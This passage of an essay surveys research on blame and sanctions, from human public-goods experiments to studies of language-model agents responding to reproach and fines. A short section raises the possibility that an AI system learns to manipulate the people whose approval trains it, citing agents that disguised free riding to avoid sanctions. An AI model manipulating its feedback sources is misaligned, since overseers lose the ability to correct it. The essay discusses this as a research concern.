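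An abolitionist can appeal to such principles if her society already has them. But many slaveholding societies used their courts and legislatures to protect slavery. Their procedures managed conflict among free people partly by denying slaves any say. To call such a peace unjust, a critic has to say that the slaves *ought* to have counted. This is a moral claim about who belongs to the community, and it doesn't follow from a description of whom the community sanctions.

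### Machines that keep learning norms

The 2025 paper applies the theory to AI systems. Leibo and colleagues want each community to be able to shape the systems it uses, within limits that the wider society sets. They also want these systems to keep learning what is appropriate from approval and disapproval, which they call "the universal interface" for such learning. For example, a comedy writer's assistant and a company's technical help desk would come to follow different rules about rude jokes.

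They are less hopeful than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that anyone can tell silly rules from important ones. A person growing up in a culture meets the same disapproval for breaking either kind, and may feel as strongly about one as about the other. If so, a machine that learned from people's sanctions would have even less to go on, and would need other information, such as evidence about who is harmed when someone breaks a rule.

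Continual learning also brings back the problem of the unfrozen classifier, which lost a good norm because it kept learning. A modern AI system can use far more information than a classifier that sees one image at a time, and could keep a written record of past offences and the reasons for punishing them. But a community that customised its assistant would still need some protection against a norm eroding just because nobody had broken it lately.

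A capable system might also learn to manipulate the people whose approval guides it. Leibo and colleagues raise this possibility and say designers should spread feedback among many sources and make it grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how. A learner needs little sophistication to start managing appearances, as the berry agents did when they recoloured plants to avoid looking like free riders.

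### Norms without rewards

In the berry and clean-up games, the researchers had to decide how many points a berry, a zap and a bonus were worth. Vinitsky and colleagues tried several sizes of bonus and penalty before choosing the ones they used. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue that having to choose such numbers is a weakness of all theories that explain norms by rewards, including their own earlier models, because small changes to the numbers can change the result dramatically and there is seldom a good way to choose them.

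Leibo and colleagues do without numerical rewards and model a person as something like a large language model that has already learned from its culture. It acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A sanction changes the answer by becoming part of what the person knows about such situations. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that people respond to incentives, but they think pattern completion can explain those responses too. They also extend the theory to reasoning, and argue that communities enforce standards of good argument by approval and disapproval, much as they enforce table manners.

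They consider their theory simpler than its rivals because it needs no rewards or fixed preferences. But it starts with a network trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many examples of people praising and blaming one another. That seems no smaller an assumption than a few numbers representing rewards or preferences. They admit that the theory explains less about where culture originally came from. The Classifier Norm Model is much cruder, but its agents start with no culture and still develop a norm, though sometimes that norm is to plant blue berries.

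## Whether condemnation restrains free riders among people

Smart would give up blaming free riders if blame didn't make them contribute. Vargas and McGeer also rely on blame having an effect, because they justify it by the moral sensitivity they expect it to produce. In his design for praise/blame agents, Stenseke assumes that disapproval alone can have the same effect as a fine. Strawson's defence of resentment depends much less on evidence that blame changes behaviour.

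The experimental evidence on whether fines restrain free riders is fairly clear. The evidence on disapproval alone, which makes up most everyday blame, is weaker and comes from fewer studies.

### Fines among strangers

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play the public goods game with the usual stakes. Everyone played ten rounds in which players could fine one another by assigning penalty points and ten in which they couldn't. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while the computer reshuffled the others after every round. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

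| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without fines | With fines | Last round without fines | Last round with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Three-quarters of the strangers gave nothing in the last round without fines. When fines became possible after ten rounds without them, contributions jumped before anyone had been fined. Players must have expected others to punish, and they were right. The further someone's contribution fell below the average, the heavier the fine. In the fixed groups, people who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

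The fines also worked on committed free riders, whom Stenseke did not include among his agents. Fehr and Gächter counted people as free riders if they gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without fines. About half of the strangers and a fifth of the people in fixed groups met this definition. These free riders gave 10 to 12 tokens more on average when others could fine them.

Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions, with 48 students, in which no two players met twice. They wanted to test whether some of the strangers had behaved well because they thought they might meet the same people again. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the earlier stranger sessions. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, they again found that cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't.

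Fines achieve these results at a high cost, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that couldn't. Fixed groups that could punish were earning more than those that couldn't by the fourth round, but strangers took nine rounds to reach that point. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that groups often earn less when their members can punish one another. They also discuss a game in which fixed groups played 50 rounds and punishment raised both contributions and earnings, although the rules limited how players could punish. Fines are therefore more worthwhile among people who deal with one another repeatedly than among people who meet once.

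### Anger

Fehr and Gächter thought anger explained why people paid to punish strangers. They asked 33 other students to imagine meeting someone who had put only 2 francs into a joint project. The median anger, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6 if the student and the other two members had each given between 14 and 18 francs, and 4 if they had each given between 3 and 7.

The free rider gives the same 2 francs in both stories, so the students' anger can't have depended only on how much they received from him. They were angrier when his contribution fell further below the others'. Strawson could say that the larger gap shows more disregard for them. Nussbaum could reply that it puts him further ahead of them, and that they mind being behind. The questionnaire doesn't settle which explanation is right.

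Students who imagined being the free rider expected the others to be even angrier, with a median of 7 when the others had given a lot. People who expect this much anger have a reason to contribute before anyone criticizes them. This result fits McGeer and Pettit's idea that imagined reactions help people follow norms, although the students were only answering questions about a story.

*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* describes an experiment that makes it harder to believe that anger is a way of teaching free riders a lesson. Players could pay to punish one another in each of ten rounds, but nobody learned how much punishment they had received until the game was over. Punishment still supported cooperation, even though a fine in one round could not change what its target did in the next.

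This result fits Strawson's view. The people who paid to impose fines were not training anyone, at least not in that game, but the prospect of being fined still gave others a reason to contribute. McGeer can accept the result too, because she never thought that people should have the good effects of blame in mind when they blame someone.

### People with nothing at stake

Strawson expected people to feel indignation on behalf of others, and Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether they would pay to act on it. In their experiment, one player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. An onlooker with 50 points could then take 3 points from the first player for each point they spent. About 60 per cent of the 22 onlookers punished gifts of less than half. A player who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, which was still more than the 50 they would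 have had after sharing equally.

Victims punished harder than onlookers. In a further experiment with 92 students, the first player lost about 14 points for every 10 held back when the recipient did the punishing, but only about 6 when a player from another pair did. Holding points back was therefore profitable only when the punishment was left to an outsider.

Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, point out that this weakness may come from the design, which gave each game only one onlooker. If three onlookers had each punished as much as the average one did, selfishness would have been very expensive. But each could also have left the punishing to the others, which is second-order free riding again.

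Paying onlookers to punish backfired in the four experiments combined in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. The 3,099 participants made 12,395 decisions about sharing 20 dollars while an onlooker could punish them, and they were less likely to split the money evenly when the onlooker earned money by punishing. This seems to be partly because payment makes the onlooker's motive unclear. Someone fined by a person with nothing to gain can infer that the person objects to what they did, but a fine from someone who profits by it may show only that the person wanted the money.

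Strawson suggested that blame has its effects partly because it is sincere, and this experiment is one of the few relevant to that claim. It also points to a difference between people and Vinitsky and colleagues' berry-planting agents, which earn a bonus for punishing with the group. Those agents don't infer why another agent zapped them, so the bonus can't weaken a zap's effect by making it seem insincere.

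### Disapproval without a fine

A fine takes money and also expresses disapproval. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) separated the two in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. Students in Lyon and at Purdue University in the United States played 30 rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In rounds 11 to 20, members of some groups could fine one another, much as the Zurich students had. Members of other groups could only send each other 0 to 10 points to show how strongly they disapproved of a contribution. These points did not affect the earnings of the sender or the recipient.

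| Average contribution (out of 20) | Rounds 1–10, no sanctions | Rounds 11–20, with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups with fines | 6.03 | 11.14 |
| Fixed groups with disapproval points | 6.55 | 8.97 |

For five rounds, disapproval worked as well as fines. After that, fines worked better, and by round 20 the difference was clear. Over these ten rounds, contributions were 2.4 tokens higher than in the first ten rounds with disapproval, and 5.1 tokens higher with fines. Contributions usually fall as a game goes on, so both figures probably understate the effect. Disapproval was also less reliable. Four of the 11 groups that used it gave no more than they had in the first ten rounds, compared with two of the 12 groups that used fines.

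After round 20, players could no longer sanction one another, and contributions fell in all 23 groups, to similar levels whether the groups had used fines or disapproval. Vargas and McGeer might have hoped for a better result, because if blame had made people more sensitive to one another's claims, they should have kept contributing. Stenseke's praise/blame agents do keep giving after the blame stops, but people notice that nobody can reproach them any more and that others are starting to hold back. The experiment gives no sign that ten rounds of anonymous points changed anyone's character, though that may be too little to do so.

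Disapproval raised giving much less among strangers. When Masclet and colleagues reshuffled the groups after every round, players who could send disapproval points gave 4.97 tokens on average. Fehr and Gächter's strangers gave 3.7 without any sanctions, so the points may have raised giving by about a token. This comparison is rough because the students and laboratories were different.

In a fixed group, a disapproval point is also a warning that the sender may stop contributing. Strangers, who will not meet the sender again, can ignore that warning. They are left with only the unpleasantness of being disapproved of, which most seem to have tolerated. But strangers who had given less than average raised their contributions more when they received more points. Masclet and colleagues call it a conjecture that the points caused this increase, since something else that varied with the points might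 explain it.

The number of people who disapproved also mattered. When points were fines, players who received even one tended to give more in the next round. When points carried only disapproval, players tended to give more only if they received over 15 of a possible 30. One person could send at most 10, so at least two had to object. Masclet and colleagues suggest that people respond to disapproval when they see that others agree about it. A man who litters in a park, for example, can dismiss a complaint from one visitor more easily than complaints from three.

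Disapproval had one advantage over fines. Some players who gave little fined players who gave a lot, and high contributors who were fined tended to give less afterwards. Neither pattern was clear when the points expressed only disapproval. Players who fined others out of spite may have seen no point in a sanction that took nothing away.

When blame is only a number on a screen, the sender can't say what was wrong, and the recipient can't explain or apologise. Spoken blame could therefore restrain free riders better than these points did, but unlike the points, it could also start a quarrel.

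Disapproval and fines seem to work best together. Two of Masclet's co-authors, Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker, found in 2005 that contributions and overall welfare were higher when players could use both than when they could use only one. A group with both can begin with a reproach, which takes little effort, and fine only the people who ignore it. The group then needs fewer fines, and people take the reproach more seriously because a fine may follow.

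Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple message appealing to players' goodwill could keep contributions high over many rounds, even though nobody could punish free riders. The message resembled Strawson's demand for goodwill but without the blame, an approach Pereboom would probably favor. The study doesn't show how a group should deal with a member who hears the appeal and still free rides.

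### When people punish contributors

In Zurich, people mostly fined free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same kind of game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that this pattern was far from universal. The students stayed in the same groups of four for ten rounds without fines and ten rounds in which they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. The table gives the average contributions in five of the cities.

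| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in the 16 cities differed only slightly in how they treated people who gave less than they did, but a great deal in how they treated people who gave as much or more. In Boston and Melbourne, hardly anyone fined people in the second group, while in some other cities students fined them as heavily as they fined free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call such fines antisocial punishment, and people contributed less in cities where it was more common. In five of the 16 cities, contributions did not rise significantly when students could fine each other.

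A fine of 18 tokens normally leaves a free rider 6 tokens worse off than a contributor. But if the group also fines full contributors 12 tokens, the free rider ends up 6 tokens better off than they do, despite paying the larger fine.

Revenge seems to be one motive. Players didn't know who had fined them, but they could guess it was someone who had contributed more. In many of the cities, students who were fined in one round spent more on fining high contributors in the next. Other players may have disliked people whose generosity made them look bad, or wanted to earn more than everyone else.

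Herrmann and colleagues also compared the results from each city with survey evidence about its country. Students punished contributors less in countries where people strongly disapproved of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was strong. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that informal sanctions work better where the police and courts also work well. Someone who trusts the authorities to deal with wrongdoers has less need to take revenge. But students in 16 cities are a small sample for drawing conclusions about whole countries, and a correlation can't show whether good courts lead people to punish more fairly or fair-minded people build better courts.

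Free riders also responded less to fines in cities where people often punished contributors. Fear of being fined for contributing is enough to explain this, but Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some cities felt less ashamed when others punished them. This possibility matters to philosophers who think of blame as a message, because a player who interprets a fine as spite has not received the complaint the sender meant to make.

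Boston and Melbourne are more like the places where these experiments are usually run than like the world as a whole. The review *Punishment* discusses a meta-analysis in which Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange pooled studies from 18 societies. They found that the chance to punish raised cooperation more in wealthy societies where people trust each other than in poorer ones with less trust. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, so the published experiments probably make punishment look more effective than it is.

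According to the same review, most studies that find a benefit prevent the targets of punishment from retaliating. Small changes in the rules can also matter. In one experiment, punishment was less likely to make people cooperate when they saw what other players earned than when they saw what those players contributed. Free riders earn the most, so showing earnings draws attention to the advantages of free riding.

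### Gossip, mockery and confrontation

Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the costly punishment seen in experiments is rare in everyday life. He thought the experiments showed that people were willing to punish, but not that this willingness kept real communities cooperating. Members of small societies mostly rely on gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which demand less of the punisher, or act together so that no one person bears the burden alone.

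The anthropologist Polly Wiessner had already described such methods in 2005. She analysed 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari who traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. They criticised each other a great deal, often through jokes and mockery. A speaker who jokes can later claim not to have been serious, and the target can change without admitting anything.

Costly punishment does occur between strangers. Fehr and Gächter mention the American petrol queues of 1979, where drivers fought people who pushed in, and one person was shot dead. Guala could reply that people remember this because it was unusual. The example also gives little support to anger as a means of keeping order.

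In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) collected 1,507 reports from 257 people about how they had responded when someone broke a norm. People were more likely to confront an offender when they had been harmed personally, valued the offender, or had some power over the offender. They were more likely to gossip when the offence was serious or disgusted them, and when they had less power or cared less about the offender.

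Fricker's kind of blame, in which the wrongdoer hears the complaint and can answer it, is therefore most likely between people who already matter to each other. Mr Knightley, for example, is fond of Emma and has some authority over her. When somebody they don't much care about commits a serious offence, people tend to talk to someone else about it. The offender may suffer as a result, but has no chance to explain or apologise, and may never find out what the complaint was.

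*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that people who confront an offender risk being disapproved of, disliked and avoided, whereas gossip and exclusion carry less risk of retaliation. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that people in richer countries tend to consider gossip more appropriate and physical confrontation less appropriate. If poorer countries follow this pattern as they grow richer, people may come to condemn each other more often through gossip.

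Wiessner's and Molho's records show what people do when someone breaks a norm, but give much less evidence of whether the offender then behaved better. They therefore support Guala's claim about which sanctions are common more firmly than any claim about which ones work. Masclet and colleagues' disapproval points are still better evidence of what works, but the points were anonymous. In a village where everybody knows everybody, someone with a bad name can lose a job or a marriage, so gossip can lead to a material sanction even if the people who gossip never intended one.

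### Any rule at all

In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a model in which punishment could make almost any behaviour stable. In the model, people punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone in a group does this, the rule can last as long as a person loses more from being punished than from obeying.

Suppose a group requires every player to throw away 10 tokens in each round. A player who refuses saves 10 tokens, but the others take 18 as punishment. A player who obeys but won't punish a rule-breaker saves perhaps 2 tokens and also loses 18. Both would do better to obey and to punish those who don't. Since everyone obeys, there is rarely anyone to punish, and the group spends almost nothing to maintain its threats. The sums would be the same if the players had to put the 10 tokens into a useful project.

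This also solves the problem of second-order free riding, but the solution works as well for a pointless or cruel rule as for a good one. The model is better at explaining why such a rule lasts than how a group came to have it. Groups that throw away half their tokens will be poorer than their neighbours, and their members may leave if they can.

*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* shows that real players can enforce a norm that harms their group. The researchers changed the public goods game so that every contribution made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players still contributed more when others could punish them, and their groups lost money as a result. In a second experiment, most people judged it inappropriate to contribute nothing, even in this game. The players had probably learned elsewhere that decent people contribute, and they held one another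 to that rule here too.

Some people also learn to condemn because others praise them for it. In a study of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million posts, William Brady and colleagues reported in 2021 that users who received more likes and shares for outraged posts went on to express more outrage. This is reinforcement learning in people, with approval rewarding the person who blames. The reward doesn't depend on whether the accusation is fair or whether the accused person has already apologised. In Masclet's experiment, disapproval worked when it came from many people at once. On social media, many people can condemn somebody within minutes, even if that person has done very little.

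This evidence supports justifying blame by its effects, but only for certain kinds of blame in certain settings. A reproach is worth trying in a lasting group where several people share the complaint, particularly if they can back it with more than words. It is a poor way to restrain a stranger who doesn't mind what others think. Vargas can accept these limits, since he thinks the right rules for blame vary with circumstances.

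The same limits apply to building agents on this evidence. An agent trained on the fines in Boston would learn to contribute, but one trained on the fines in Athens would learn much less about contributing, although students in both cities played the same game.

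## Whether language models respond to sanctions and apply them as people do

The agents in BridgeWorld and the berry game could register a sanction only as a number. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read a complaint and reply to it, so people can reproach them in the ordinary way. To compare their responses with people's, we can ask whether a model changes its conduct when someone tells it off, whether it does so when threatened with a fine, and whether it expects condemnation only for things that most people would condemn. A model might resemble people in some of these respects and not in others.

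### Learning in a conversation and learning from reward

A language model computes each message from the text of the conversation so far and from its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. A reproach during a chat becomes part of the conversation's text and can change the next message, but it doesn't change the weights, which normally stay fixed once training ends.

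If a man tells a model to stop giving him unsolicited advice, it may stop for the rest of the chat but give just as much the next day, unless its designers have given it a record of earlier chats. If the company instead trained the model on thousands of complaints like his, the model would give less unwanted advice to everyone, including people who had never complained.

Blame changes the habits of BridgeWorld agents, which is why they keep giving after it stops. Leibo and colleagues' formula, in which remembered disapproval makes an act less likely, is closer to how an already trained model responds to a reproach earlier in a chat. An experiment within one chat can therefore show how such a model responds to a reproach, but not whether reproaches would change its habits.

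### Breaking a rule that nobody has stated

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts language models into group chats whose other members follow an unstated rule. In one kind of chat, students are reacting to their exam results, and the group greets bad news with dark jokes. A model that offers sympathy breaks the rule, and the others show disapproval, perhaps by scolding or mocking it. Many of the rules come in opposite pairs, such as using titles in one group and first names in another, so a model cannot succeed in every group by behaving the same way.

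The language model Gemini 3 Flash played the three or four other members, all characters who knew the rule. The model under test was told only the setting, its own character and a little about the others. It could write a message, react to one or stay silent, and each chat lasted at most eight turns. Each of the six models tested took part in 1,000 chats. Gemini 3 Flash then labelled the breaches, sanctions and "repairs" in the transcripts. A repair was any apology, retraction, change of tone or other retreat within three turns of a sanction.

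| Model | Repairs after sanctions | Correlation between examples seen and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

The characters sanctioned Claude in 547 chats and Mistral in 573, so the two models seem to have broken rules about equally often at first. They differed more in what they did after being sanctioned.

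The last column concerns learning by example. For each chat in which a model broke the rule, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the others had demonstrated the rule before the breach, and calculated what share of the model's later moves broke it again. A negative correlation means that a model broke the rule less often after seeing more examples. Only Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a clear effect.

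Models made a repair after 80.4 per cent of direct reproaches but only 61.4 per cent of mocking ones. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as disapproval, much as Jean Briggs missed her Inuit hosts' early warnings. The comparison between the two rates is rough, because the characters delivered the intended kind of sanction in only about 72 per cent of the chats that called for one.

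Groups had difficulty changing some habits that models had learned in training. Models followed a group's style of address 99 per cent of the time when it was informal, but only 64 per cent when it was formal.

The experiment has almost no unsanctioned breaches for comparison, because somebody objected in more than 99 per cent of the chats in which a model broke the rule. Some models might have changed their tone within three turns even if nobody had objected. Jacniacki and Bilski also acknowledge that Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the transcripts, may have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is from the same model family.

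### Apologies and retreats

A model counts as having made a repair if it apologises, withdraws its remark or simply starts making dark jokes. The measure therefore combines behaviour that might show uptake with behaviour that shows only compliance.

A model that switched from sympathy to a dark joke may have done more than comply, since nobody stated the rule and it had to work out what the group disliked. Watson thinks a moral demand makes sense only if the person it addresses can understand it, and these models apparently understood what the others wanted. But someone can understand what a group wants without thinking it was wrong to do otherwise. The chats also test manners more than morals, and a newcomer who sympathises with a student over a bad mark has a good excuse anyway, because they meant well and didn't know the custom.

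The scoring also counts giving in as a success every time, so a model that gave in to every complaint would get full marks. Emma Woodhouse defended her joke before she was sorry for it, and Mr Knightley granted part of her defence. A model that defended itself as she did, and was still arguing three turns later, would fail. Including unfair reproaches could show whether a model weighs complaints and resists some of them, or yields to them all just to end the disapproval. Jacniacki and Bilski recognise the danger in yielding, and warn that models that are better at reading a group may also copy its cruelty.

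### Fines between models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a public goods game where, unlike in the group chats, they could lose tokens. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Members of that group received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away. The agents could not talk, and the program changed their labels every round so that none could build a reputation.

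The human figures come from an experiment that Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in 2006. The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 | 92.9% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 99.6% |
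| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 28.0% |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence. But the ratio may partly reflect how the other players behaved. None of the four models in the upper rows ever gave 5 tokens or fewer, so their groups had no free riders by the researchers' definition and little reason to punish anyone. Rewards also left the group's total unchanged, because each one moved a token from one player to another, whereas each punishment destroyed 4 tokens.

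Groups of Llama agents gave as much as people did while hardly punishing at all. The possibility of a fine may still have kept them generous, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because the agents chose their own group and none were assigned to play without sanctions.

The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. In one explanation it wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would earn the most. This resembles the selfish player in Fehr and Gächter's prediction. The results for two other reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, come from a single run each.

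### When punishment didn't help

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made the missing comparison by running Herrmann and colleagues' game with and without a punishment stage on six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The table shows average contributions in the tenth and last round.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
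| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

The contrast comes partly from how people and models play without punishment. People's contributions fall as the game goes on, and the threat of fines prevents this. The models' contributions usually stayed level or rose even without fines, so there was no decline to prevent. The models could still have contributed more, but the groups with punishment gave slightly less than those without it.

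A fine deters a player only if the player expects it, connects it with giving too little, and has some reason to keep the tokens. Teo's models were weak on the first two conditions, because they hardly adjusted their play from round to round and mostly kept contributing even when he told them it was the last round. They may also have had no reason to keep the tokens. People in Zurich took their earnings home, but a model has no use for tokens, and the instructions in Teo's neutral version explained the payoffs without telling the models to earn as much as they could.

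Agents also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, agents that gave more received more punishment, as contributors did in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. Revenge doesn't explain this, because agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish more in the next. In the models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model mostly punished low contributors. Teo treats these results as provisional, since the pattern changed with the size of the model and the wording of the instructions. His program also counted any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

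He also renamed punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points", without changing what it did. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions. If the models had taken punishment as a message of disapproval, the name might have made some difference.

The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, later tested a wider range, though these were also fairly small models that run on a single consumer graphics card. He could compare final contributions with and without punishment for nine of them. In four, contributions were lower when players could punish, in one case by about 10 of the 20 points each player received. The drop was larger for models that spent more on punishment. The two that never punished, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, contributed the same amount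 either way.

Bin Tareaf also found that such results can change easily. In a different game, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, reversing only the order in which the two choices were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. It would be odd for a person in an experiment on blame to change this much because of the order of a list.

### Talking about what each should give

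GPT-4o's cooperation also varies from study to study. It gave about 14 of 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. But *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports no cooperation from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or o1-preview in another public goods game with punishment. When the agents could message one another, they cooperated perfectly. An agent running on Mixtral explained that it would not punish yet because this might start "a cycle of retaliation".

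Agents that design their own rules also seem to avoid letting individuals fine each other. In the 30 runs that *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes, agents that discussed how to govern themselves never proposed that players pay to punish each other. They proposed penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. People may be similar, since they often prefer a common authority to private punishment when they can choose.

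*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) compared talking with another mild sanction, the loss of partners. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 10 tokens each per round. In some versions, agents rated their partners, and those with poor ratings were less likely to be picked for later groups. In others, the groups talked before each contribution. Agents that had given less than their partners raised their next contribution a little when poor ratings could lose them partners, and much more when the group talked.

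Talking left average contributions roughly unchanged for three of the four models and lowered them by about one token for the fourth. It seems to have pulled low contributors towards what the group was doing, which helps only if that is worthwhile.

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried to find out why agents cooperated, since the same contribution can come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation. After each round they privately asked each agent what members usually gave and what a member ought to give. The agents saw their own answers when they next decided how much to give, and this alone raised every model's contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. The method is a little like the appeal to goodwill in Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's experiment, which also worked without blaming anyone.

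Agents that gave less than they said they should tended to make up about a fifth of the difference in the next round, though GPT-4o-mini did not. In a person, this correction might come from guilt, a response to the demands that Strawson says we make on ourselves. But the agents may only have been keeping the amounts they gave consistent with what they had just written.

### A model trained on shared rewards

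The models' weights stayed fixed during all these games. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a model at successive stages of training. Up to nine copies worked together on tasks such as data analysis and software, one as chief executive and the others as specialists. Every copy received the same reward, which depended on how well the whole group had done.

The researchers also had the model play a public goods game. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training. Without one, they peaked at 81 per cent and later fell to 31. The largest gap was more than 60 percentage points, about as large as the gap between people who could punish and people who couldn't in the human figures Teo used.

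This is only one model, but it is enough to show that not all language models ignore the threat of punishment. The result also separates the two kinds of learning. The model learned of the threat from the rules of the game in its prompt, while training had changed how much it gave when there was no threat. Training on a group reward did not teach it to contribute regardless of the circumstances.

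### How much condemnation models expect

Someone can know that an act breaks a norm without knowing whether anyone will object. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 short descriptions of misconduct, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's work, in a dataset called NormReact. They asked 871 people what observers would and should do, and how everyone involved would feel. The observer could be a close friend or relative, a more distant acquaintance such as a colleague, or a stranger.

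| Observer | Expected to do nothing | Expected to confront the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend or relative | 22% | 35% |
| Colleague or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected strangers to feel more anger, contempt and disgust than close friends would, but to do less about it. Rai and colleagues explain this by who has the standing to criticize. A man's sister may have the right to tell him that he has behaved badly, while a stranger who did so would seem to be interfering. Darwall similarly thinks that people who blame someone claim an authority over him that they may not have.

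Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions. They predicted too much condemnation, and matched people's answers less well as the observer became more distant. The three smaller models, which anyone can download, greatly overestimated how much acquaintances would gossip. The larger models and one of the smaller ones correctly predicted that strangers often do nothing. When asked what observers *should* do rather than what they would do, the models shifted from gossip towards confronting the offender, while people still favoured restraint.

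The models also predicted less often than people did that observers would feel ashamed or guilty about what the offender had done. These feelings made up about 19 per cent of the emotions that people named for close friends and relatives, compared with 4 to 11 per cent in the models' answers. For acquaintances and strangers, the models' figure was close to zero. The observers in the models' answers mostly just condemned the offender, whereas a mother who is ashamed of her son's rudeness may apologise for him or talk to him privately.

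Rai and colleagues suggest that the models learned from writing that contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, and that later training may have rewarded firm moral judgements. The first explanation is plausible, because people who see a stranger drop litter and walk on seldom write about it. People often express outrage in writing online, and Brady and colleagues found that approval encourages them to express more. But Rai and colleagues did not test models before and after each stage of training, so they can't say where the bias comes from.

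The human answers in this study, like the models', are expectations of how others would react, not records of actual condemnation. Rai and colleagues note that people may also overestimate how harshly others react. If they do, the models' answers are even further from the truth than they are from the human answers. The raters were also answering about American life, and their answers might have been different elsewhere.

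A biased prediction can still do harm. If a chatbot overestimates how angry someone's colleagues will be about a mistake, that person may hide it. If many people believed such answers, they could come to think their communities are more punitive than they are, and maintain norms that most of them privately dislike.

### A hundred agents and some cheats

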